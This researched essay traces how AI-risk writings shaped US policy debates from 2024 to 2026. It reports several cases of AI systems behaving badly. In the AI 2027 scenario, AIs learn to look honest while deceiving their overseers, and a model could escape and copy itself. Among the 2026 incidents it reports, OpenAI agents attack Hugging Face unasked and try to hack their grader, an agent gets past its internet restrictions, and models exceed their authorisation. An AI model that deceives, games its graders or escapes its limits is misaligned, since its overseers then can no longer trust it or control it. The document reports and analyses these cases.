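On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that lawmakers "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of 32 recommendations. The commissioners wanted the government to offer long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and they wanted the Pentagon to give the project's suppliers its highest priority rating. The Washington Times carried the proposal in its national-security newsletter a week later.

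The recommendation looks a lot like Aschenbrenner's Project, which also relied on contracts with private companies and took the atomic bomb program as its model. The commissioners would have had time to read his essay, which came out five months before their report. But the recommendation does not name him, and the comparison to the Manhattan Project was already common. Altman had approached Musk about a "Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015.

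The idea did not clearly come from the Commission's hearings either. The Commission held its hearing on emerging technologies in February 2024, four months before the essay appeared, so no witness there could have cited it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, explained the proposal to Reuters without mentioning Aschenbrenner. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes* reprints his argument that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, a common view among people who study military history. The evidence that the essay led to the recommendation is weak, because nothing published shows that a commissioner had read it.

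The report offered little support for its main proposal. In almost 800 pages, it mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending the programme. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive areas, but also required them to beat the sharpest human minds at every task. A programme could reach the first goal years before the second. The report also referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These slips suggest that nobody who knew the technology well had checked the proposal, though they do not refute it.

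The commissioners offered no plan for controlling AGI once the country had it. Aschenbrenner had at least wanted a lead so that developers would have time for safety work.

### Whether China was racing

Helberg also told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The Commission's report gave no evidence for this. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the report described the US and China as "neck and neck" in critical technologies, with the leader depending on the technology. That comparison does not show that China had a national programme to build AGI.

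China's best-known statement of its AI ambitions is a 2017 plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. The plan sets industrial policy targets, such as an AI industry worth a trillion yuan. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, argued in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that there was little evidence that China was racing to build AGI, and that American talk of a race could help start one.

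One reasonable reply is that a public plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT's release. Another is that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose stated aim was AGI, released R1, a reasoning model not far behind the best American ones. A government can also suddenly adopt a successful company's project as its own.

The doubts about China weaken Helberg's argument more than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner had written that the Chinese Communist Party probably did not yet take AGI seriously, and that this was the "saving grace" that gave American laboratories time to improve their security. He expected it to "wake up" when AI companies became enormously valuable and software engineers began to lose work to machines. His argument therefore depends on China joining the race later, not on its already racing in 2024. But if China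 had not yet decided whether to race, an American crash programme was one of the things most likely to make it do so.

### The charge that he was creating the race

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a long reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains this worry using *securitisation*, a concept from international relations. Securitisation happens when someone with authority declares that something threatens survival, the audience agrees, and measures that nobody would normally tolerate become acceptable. For example, if air pollution from a power station killed ten people a year across the border, almost no one would expect the neighbouring country to bomb it. Many people would expect that if a missile from the same place killed five, even though fewer people had died.

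The reply relies on a 2023 dissertation by Nathan Sears, who examined ten dangers to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, ozone depletion and climate change. He found that governments tended to handle such dangers badly when they treated them as questions of national survival, and better when they saw them as threats to everyone. After 1945, for instance, the great powers failed to put atomic energy under international control because each worried more about falling behind the other.

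Aschenbrenner's language fits the first pattern. By the reply's count, he mentioned "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. He used "existential" seven times, but only one use clearly referred to AGI's danger to humanity, while three described a race with China.

These counts show what he emphasised but don't measure its effect, and Sears's pattern has another possible explanation. Leaders may treat a technology as a matter of national survival because it offers a real military advantage. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer offered none, so they were easier to give up. Biological weapons are a fairer comparison. Governments agreed to ban them in 1972, which supports the critics. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which supports Aschenbrenner's fear of cheating.

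Readers of the reply argued about whether Aschenbrenner was describing events or trying to cause them. One accepted much of his forecast but felt he had written it to make a story come true through "self-fulfilling prophecy". Another answered that his claims were factual, so anyone who thought them wrong should explain why. That answer works for his forecasts about chips and algorithms, which do not depend on who believes them, but it works less well for his forecast that officials will start a government project, because officials who read it may be more willing to start one if they think it inevitable.

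The reply also contains the more practical objection that if superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have a powerful reason to attack before America finished building it. The same commenter who accepted much of the forecast doubted that mouse-sized drones could disable the weapons, because their batteries would be too small to do much. But China might attack merely because it believed the threat was real. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in a footnote that there would be a big incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters, but he did not explain how the Project would survive such an attack.

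### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy around that incentive. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction. Schmidt was the former head of Google and an early investor in Anthropic, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they argued against an American Manhattan Project for AGI because rivals would try to stop it.

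They expected a standoff, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence could spy on the project, then secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Since each state would know the others could do this, none would try to dominate the rest. The three also wanted to keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists, and to have more chips made in America.

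Their plan conflicts with Aschenbrenner's on secrecy. He wanted to hide the work from China as completely as possible, while their plan requires each side to see enough of the other's work to know when to object. A state that could see nothing might attack on a rumour. Deterrence would also weaken if better algorithms allowed a small, hidden cluster to do what once took an enormous one. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an unmistakable attack, but the trigger under their plan would be a training run, and nobody has agreed which training run would count as a bid for dominance.

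Yudkowsky's 2023 plan had also depended on threats to destroy data centres, but he wanted to use those threats to enforce a worldwide ban. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected ordinary AI competition to continue while the threat remained in place. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had announced such a doctrine by the end of 2025.

### What governments did next

Aschenbrenner called America's export controls on AI chips "incredibly prescient", but he could not have caused them, because the Biden administration introduced them in October 2022, before he published. After he published, the government both tightened and loosened the controls. In January 2025 Biden extended them to much of the world, but Trump's officials withdrew that rule in May. They also stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip made for that market, in April, then allowed sales again in the summer in return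 for a share of the revenue. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200.

This was the opposite of what both Aschenbrenner and Amodei had asked for. Aschenbrenner had also warned against building AI clusters in "dictatorships that offer easy money", but in May 2025 Trump announced deals for very large data centres in the Gulf monarchies. The administration's willingness to sell other countries the means of making AI suggests that its officials thought more about exports and market share than about AI as a decisive weapon.

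Aschenbrenner's prediction that China would steal key breakthroughs by mid-2026 is hard to check, because successful espionage usually stays secret. OpenAI did suspect that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If it did, guards and security clearances would not have stopped it, because DeepSeek did not need to break into a laboratory to get those outputs.

Security at AI laboratories remained well below what Aschenbrenner wanted. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most companies at level two or three on a five-level scale, and estimates that reaching the fifth, which could resist the most capable states, might take five years of research. In a talk titled *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force described a group of about 40 people from across the industry who hoped to make that level available to American laboratories within three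 years. The goal is close to Aschenbrenner's, but the research organization RAND deserves more of the credit than he does. The name SL5 and the five-level scale come from a report that RAND published shortly before his essay, and he recommended that report as the best public source on the subject.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan called for secure data centres for the military and intelligence agencies, and for officials to help companies protect their work from spies and disloyal staff. Both measures were in line with Aschenbrenner's views. But the plan also encouraged American companies to release models whose weights anyone can download, whereas he had argued that releasing everything openly would hand superintelligence to China. The plan presented the race largely as a commercial one, which America would win if the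 rest of the world used its technology.

Philipp Dubach judged that Aschenbrenner's forecasts were more accurate on computing and energy than on politics. Companies did invest heavily in data centres, and The New Atlantis compared his Project with Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025. They said it would cost up to $500 billion, which private investors would provide. The essay's forecast of this spending is not evidence that the essay caused it. Aschenbrenner opened by reporting that people in San Francisco were already talking about trillion-dollar clusters, so he was partly passing on the companies' own plans.

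On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, the closest thing to a Manhattan Project for AI. The order compares the mission to the wartime project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the government's supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research in fields such as energy and materials. It does not merge the AI companies, move their researchers to a secret site or make AGI the goal. There is only weak evidence that Aschenbrenner or the Commission influenced the order, since the department grew out of the original Manhattan Project and had its own reason to make the comparison. Aschenbrenner expected his version of the Project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to count that forecast as wrong.

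## AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies among legislators, 2025–2026

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a story he wrote with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. It is set around the year by which Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, had thought AGI plausible. Within two months, US Vice President JD Vance mentioned that he had read it. That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called for a worldwide halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in October the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence. A year later, some members of Congress also wanted such a ban, but they are much harder to connect to these texts than Vance is to *AI 2027*.

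### A forecast in the form of a story

AI 2027 follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The story begins in mid-2025 with AI assistants that bungle simple errands, and from January 2027 it goes month by month. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster, a "progress multiplier" of 1.5. In January 2027, Agent-2 raises the multiplier to three. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other computers, copy itself and avoid detection.

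Even a very high multiplier would run into limits. Suppose human researchers halve the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if humans would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, AI researchers would run out after 18 to 37 days. By then the cost would have fallen by a factor of 32 to about 1,000.

In the story, China's leaders take AGI seriously in mid-2026, start merging the country's AI research into one group, and plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights. The plot divides in the third quarter of 2027, when AI systems are doing all of OpenBrain's research. The company has graded its AIs on how impressive their research is and has trained them to be honest, but it can punish only the lies it catches, so the AIs have learned to look honest. Kokotajlo explained this problem to the *New York Times*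 columnist Ross Douthat in a podcast, transcribed as Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Researchers find signs of this deception, and the company has to choose between an easy fix and a thorough one.

In the "race" ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain chooses the easy fix. Its AIs keep deceiving people, gain control of factories and weapons because China is close behind, and eventually kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain accepts a delay and rebuilds its models so that people can follow their reasoning. Humanity survives, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

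AI 2027 was written one period at a time through to an ending, then scrapped and rewritten from the start. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the choices of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. AI 2027 treats its forecast as less reliable from 2027, when AI in the story starts to speed up its own development. It estimates that progress that year could be up to five times faster or slower, so what takes 12 months in the story might take ten weeks or five years.

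The AI 2027 team chose a story partly because claims about the future are often too vague to check, whereas specific predictions would let people see later who had been right. Writing out every step also made the team notice questions they had missed. Kokotajlo had some reason to trust the method. In a rougher scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The blogger Scott Alexander presents the new scenario as the sequel in his announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander, whose essay against making AI open had reached OpenAI's founders in 2016, volunteered to rewrite the team's material in an engaging style.

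*AI 2027* was explicitly presented as a prediction, not a recommendation, so officials could finish it without learning what its authors wanted them to do.

### What Vance said

Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome four days after releasing his podcast with Kokotajlo. It was the day after Pope Leo XIV's inauguration, and Vance had just met the Pope. The interview appeared on 21 May, according to Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025).

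The AI blogger thezvi reprinted most of Vance's comments on AI in *AI #117*. Vance worried about teenagers becoming attached to chatbots that did not have their interests at heart, a world with no cybersecurity where nobody's bank account was safe, and AI interfering with communications in space. He added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," although he had not listened to the podcast. He did not name the paper, but Kokotajlo had just been on the show to discuss *AI 2027*, and Douthat seemed to know which paper he meant.

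Vance brought up AI 2027 himself in a recorded interview within weeks of its publication, which is strong evidence that he had read at least part of it. He mentioned it straight after listing dangers that worried him, which is moderate evidence that it had added to his worries.

Vance had not accepted the forecast in *AI 2027*, however. Earlier in the interview he said he expected "a relatively slow pace of change", and he compared AI to the cash machine, which had left America with more bank tellers than before. Kokotajlo had already argued to Douthat that such comparisons would fail because AGI could also do whatever new jobs people moved into. Matthew Yglesias, in *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, pointed out that the number of bank tellers had peaked in 2007 and since fallen by about half. He gave Vance credit for engaging with the subject when Trump and most Democrats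 did not, but thought Vance's answers made little sense.

Douthat's last question on AI was whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He mentioned the arms race as a difficulty. Vance said he did not know. If America paused and China did not, he asked, might Americans find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."? He also said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI but that the Church was, and he hoped the Pope would take on that role. (When Leo published an encyclical on AI a year later, Vance called it "profound", according to Inquirer's *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'* (2026).)

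### Whether the scenario made a pause discussable

This answer encouraged some readers. thezvi had expected much worse. He took Vance to mean that he would pause if it was necessary and China did the same, and thought this was a reasonable starting position. American officials had treated most new technologies as contests with China for a decade, so it was a good result for one piece of writing that the vice president did not immediately dismiss a pause.

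Others thought *AI 2027* had failed with Vance, the most powerful reader it was likely to get. He had described the choice as one between pausing and beating China, and in their view, officials who see it that way will always choose to beat China.

He did not get that belief from the scenario. In February 2025, two months before it came out, he had warned a summit in Paris against "excessive regulation" of AI, and in Rome Douthat brought up the arms race first. But *AI 2027* gave him little reason to drop the belief. Kokotajlo told Douthat, much as Aschenbrenner had argued, that a country that held back its superintelligences while a rival used its own freely would be completely outmatched after a year or so. In the scenario, both governments keep racing because they fear this.

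Vance's answer fairly described half the argument. He asked what a Chinese AI might do to Americans, but he left out the other half, which is that a country can win the race and still be destroyed by its own AI.

### Vance in 2026

Vance's later remarks mostly support the pessimists. At a White House briefing on 19 May 2026, a reporter asked about a mandatory government review of new AI models. According to The Dialog's *'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026), Vance replied that President Trump "wants us to win the AI race against all other countries in the world". He admitted that AI had "some downsides" but thought the administration had found the right balance between safety and innovation.

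A slowdown became a practical question that September, when the heads of several leading AI companies supported one. Vance rejected it. He told Americans not to be scared and called the companies' efforts to get regulation a "Trojan horse", as Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. In 2025 he had said the difficulty was that China might not pause, but now he also distrusted the company heads who were asking for a slowdown.

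Vance was still uneasy about AI, mostly for moral and religious reasons. He told Air Force Academy graduates that humans must make life-and-death decisions. On a Christian podcast, he said he sensed "weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies and mentioned a burial ceremony for a retired model, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). These worries are closer to what he had told Douthat about chatbots and the Church than to the plot of *AI 2027*.

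After the November 2026 midterm elections, Vance told students at Samford University in Alabama that superintelligence "will be just fine" as long as people remembered that man must control the robots. His reason, according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*, was that God had given dominion over the earth to man and not to a machine. Kokotajlo and his co-authors would agree that people ought to be in control, but *AI 2027* describes a company that wants to control its AIs and wrongly thinks it does, because nobody can see what they are really trying to do.

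Vance might not have been able to change the policy even if the scenario had fully persuaded him. Trump had said that September, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and had dismissed the companies' concerns as a hoax. The evidence that *AI 2027* changed any decision by Vance or the administration is weak.

### The date and the detail

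Vance skipped the podcast, so he missed Kokotajlo saying that he now expected the scenario's events to happen in about 2028, a year later than the title suggested.

In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note to its website explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their medians had been somewhat later. A median here is the date by which someone thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2028. In the August 2026 AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the story's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The authors were open about this, but people who read the story in its first weeks, as Vance did, would not have seen the note.

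A story this detailed may also persuade people more than it should. Every added detail is another chance to be wrong. If a plot has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. Yet readers tend to find a story more likely as details are added. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in relations between Washington and Moscow was, and another group how likely both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break were. The second group gave a higher probability, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

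Readers also doubted particular steps in *AI 2027*. One commenter in the forum thread *AGI probably not 2027* thought the story gave the White House implausible foresight, though he said his anger about Trump's tariffs might be clouding his judgement.

Lifland agreed on the podcast that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but he thought it was still worth working out a specific possibility in detail, even an unlikely one. A commenter in the forum thread replied that critics should write their own scenarios so that people could compare them with *AI 2027*. The *AI 2027* team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones.

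Rival scenarios would help someone who read several, but a busy official may read only one. The two endings of AI 2027 don't give such a reader much sense of the uncertainty either, because they share the same events until late 2027 and superintelligence arrives in both. Still, at least one powerful reader, Vance, went on expecting slow change after reading it.

### The argument for a halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. They give no timetable, and their argument doesn't depend on when it is built.

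Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how engineers make AI, and describe modern systems as grown rather than built. A computer adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well on its training tasks. Nobody writes the system's behaviour line by line, and the engineers do not know what most of the numbers mean. Training selects for behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training.

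Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with human evolution. Our ancestors did better if they ate energy-rich food, so we inherited a taste for sweet things. We now satisfy it with sucralose, which gives us almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution had favoured would not have predicted artificial sweeteners. In the same way, they argue, a superintelligence would probably end up wanting something its makers never intended and could not have guessed. They expect it would then compete with people for resources, as in Bostrom's argument, and win.

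Yudkowsky had already argued in his 2023 TIME essay that the first failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Tests on weaker systems would not show whether a more powerful one is safe, because they cannot show how a system would act once it was able to take over the world.

The weakest step in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is from slightly wrong goals to everyone's death. Today's models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so their goals might turn out much closer to ours than the book's sucralose example suggests. They might also pursue those goals in moderation, as most people do. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a small difference in goals becomes a large one when a mind has the power to rearrange the world. That is true of a mind that pursues its goals without limit, but it is hard to know in advance whether training would produce one.

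In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would not help for one company or country to stop, because a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere. They therefore want an international treaty much like the ban Yudkowsky proposed in TIME. They suggest limiting anyone who is not monitored to as few as eight of the best chips of 2024, and they would also ban publishing research that makes AI more efficient.

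A freeze would directly answer Vance's question about China, because China would have to stop too. Soares made the case for one to a foreign-policy audience on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The host asked whether the United States, China and the other leading countries could feasibly agree to it.

Aschenbrenner had called a safety treaty fanciful because a country that cheated would win everything. Yudkowsky and Soares think that country's people would die along with everyone else, so no government that understood the danger would want to cheat. Governments would have to believe this before they signed, because a leader who thought his own scientists had even a fair chance of controlling a superintelligence would still be tempted to build one in secret.

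### The Statement on Superintelligence and Congress

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement set no time limit, unlike the institute's 2023 letter, and left open how governments would enforce a ban.

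By September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were backing a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026). Their aim matches that of both the book and the statement, so the similarity cannot show which of them influenced the two legislators, if either did.

The timing suggests that other events mattered more than the two texts. Congress became alarmed nearly a year after both came out, in the week when a departing Anthropic researcher's warning spread widely online. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, traced the alarm to warnings from Anthropic insiders. Members had also learned that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together to hack another AI company, Hugging Face, an attack that Senator Josh Hawley was investigating.

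Most of the other ideas in Congress that week fell well short of a halt. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes several. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aircraft, and "kill switches" for AI systems that behave dangerously. Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill that would require developers to test models with government experts, and Republican Senator Ted Cruz hoped to make progress on it with her. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for urgent talks with China on safety rules. According to the article, there was little sign that Congress would pass any of them.

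The *Statement on Superintelligence* did have a personal connection to the Senate through Max Tegmark, whose institute had published it, and Hinton, who had signed it. Sanders invited both to a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, along with Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, as Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Senators could therefore hear the case for a ban from Tegmark without having read the statement. But Hinton is one of the best-known scientists in the field, and Sanders would have had good reason to invite him even if he had not signed the statement.

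| Text | Official | What the official said | What the official did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | JD Vance | He had read it, and did not know whether America could pause | Opposed a slowdown in 2026 | Strong that he read it; weak that it changed a decision |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Superintelligence should be banned | Backed a bill to ban it | Weak |
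| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Bernie Sanders | Congress was "far behind" on AI | Invited its organizer and a signatory to brief senators | Weak |

Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, called the Anthropic researcher's warning "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". He was exaggerating, since AI researchers had been testifying to Congress since at least 2023. But if he was even roughly right, most politicians had not noticed the warning published 17 months earlier by Kokotajlo, who had also worked at a leading AI company.

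## The 2026 appeals to slow AI and the decisions that followed

In 2026 some of the most prominent appeals to slow AI came from the people building it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote a series of essays about the dangers, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter. This makes influence harder to judge. When Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's book, he was endorsing a warning someone else had written, and he would decide how to act on it. Amodei could decide how fast Anthropic trained its models, so his essays may reflect decisions he had already made. Any influence they had is easier to see in other companies and in governments.

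### The three texts

Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) called it a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explained as millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he thought humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". His remedies included training models on a written set of values and monitoring them constantly. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he thought the law should start by requiring every leading company to be open about its safety practices.

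The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July. A copy of the signatory list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) includes 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

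Some news reports, such as 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), made the letter sound stronger than it was. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) more accurately described it as a request for tools to slow AI if that ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, reprinted the company's statement that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The signatories of the 2023 pause letter had quoted a very similar phrase from OpenAI and replied that the point had already come.

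On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (*recursive self-improvement*). The other was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

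His plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, which might require antitrust exemptions from governments. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, particularly China, while guarding against secret cheating.

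The evaluators matter to the other two steps because a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody can check it. But in the 2013 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams usually took more risks when they knew how capable their rivals were. Evaluators would therefore help most by reporting whether a company kept its promises, and might do some harm by revealing how far ahead it was.

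Amodei suggested checkpoints rather than an open-ended pause, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its makers would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. He said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and he compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

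This is a reasonable point about research, but the signatories of the 2023 letter had also asked for regulators and independent audits, which take a long time to set up. Those would have been useful in 2026 even if nobody had learned anything from GPT-4.

### Incidents, texts and pauses

The order of events suggests that accidents did more than essays to make companies pause.

| Date in 2026 | Text | Incident or decision |
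|---|---|---|
| 26 January | "The Adolescence of Technology" | |
| 11–13 July | | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 20 July | | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" | |
| 30 July | | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organizations during tests |
| 18 August | | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 31 August | | Anthropic discloses a halt to external cyber evaluations |
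| 12 September | "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit evaluators |
| By 25 September | | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | | Report that OpenAI is shelving GPT-6.1 Astra's release |
| 29 September | | Six companies sign the White House accord |

OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. It announced the pause 25 days before Amodei's September essay, so the essay cannot have caused it. Before Amodei published it, Anthropic had also halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

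The Hugging Face attack is a much better explanation for both announcements than the employees' letter. OpenAI had learned eight days before the letter that its own agents were probably to blame for the attack. The letter also came before both announcements, but its signatories had asked the government for tools to slow AI later and had not asked their employers to stop anything that summer.

OpenAI's September pause came within two weeks of the essay, so on timing alone the essay could have contributed. But news agencies again connected the pause to what the agents had done. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past its internet restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press tied the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to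 release publicly in October, also did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do in internal tests.

The evidence that the essay caused the September decisions is weak. It may still have made them easier, because a company loses less by pausing if its rivals have just agreed in public that everyone should go more slowly. But nobody involved has said so on record, and OpenAI had already paused training once without that reassurance.

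There is better evidence that the incidents influenced the essay. Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of the two things that convinced him, and in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a* he called the speed of progress a "warning sign". He did not credit a book or anyone else's essay. He may also have been partly answering researchers who had left Anthropic and spoken about existential threats, though he did not list this as a reason. CNBC noted that he published after they spoke out, in a report that appears as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

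Amodei borrowed the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' letter, which his essay links to. But he had signed that letter himself, so his use of the phrase does not show that the letter changed his mind.

### A pledge and a matching pledge

The September essay had its clearest effect on Altman. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators without waiting for others to do the same. Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

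Altman made the same promise as Amodei on the same day, which is very hard to explain unless he was responding to him. This is strong evidence that Amodei's essay led to OpenAI's pledge, though Altman may have been more worried about looking less careful than Anthropic than about the danger Amodei described. He might also have let evaluators in eventually without the essay. In 2015 he had suggested that outsiders review parts of the code for superhuman AI, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already investigated the Hugging Face attack.

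Other company heads responded quickly. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, posted about outside evaluation. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites their posts, along with those of Amodei, Altman and Musk, as calls for such evaluation. Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic, implying on 15 September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

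More than 100 researchers and other specialists signed the Forum's letter, which came out six days after Amodei's essay. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control over their findings, no payment that depended on those findings, and no other significant business with the company they were assessing. They were evidently worried that companies might choose friendly evaluators and present the evaluations as independent.

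### The White House accord

President Trump at first rejected new restraints. By 14 September he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary.

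The accord has four layers of checks. A company must first have technical controls on its models, then an internal team that checks whether the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls independently. Finally, a committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or set a single testing method.

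Amodei's essay could have influenced the third layer. Only 17 days before the accord, it had made outside evaluation a leading topic, and two of the signatory companies had already promised such evaluation. But independent auditing was an old idea, and the accord's drafters also had the summer's incidents in mind. The signatories promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This promise seems to be a response to the Hugging Face attack.

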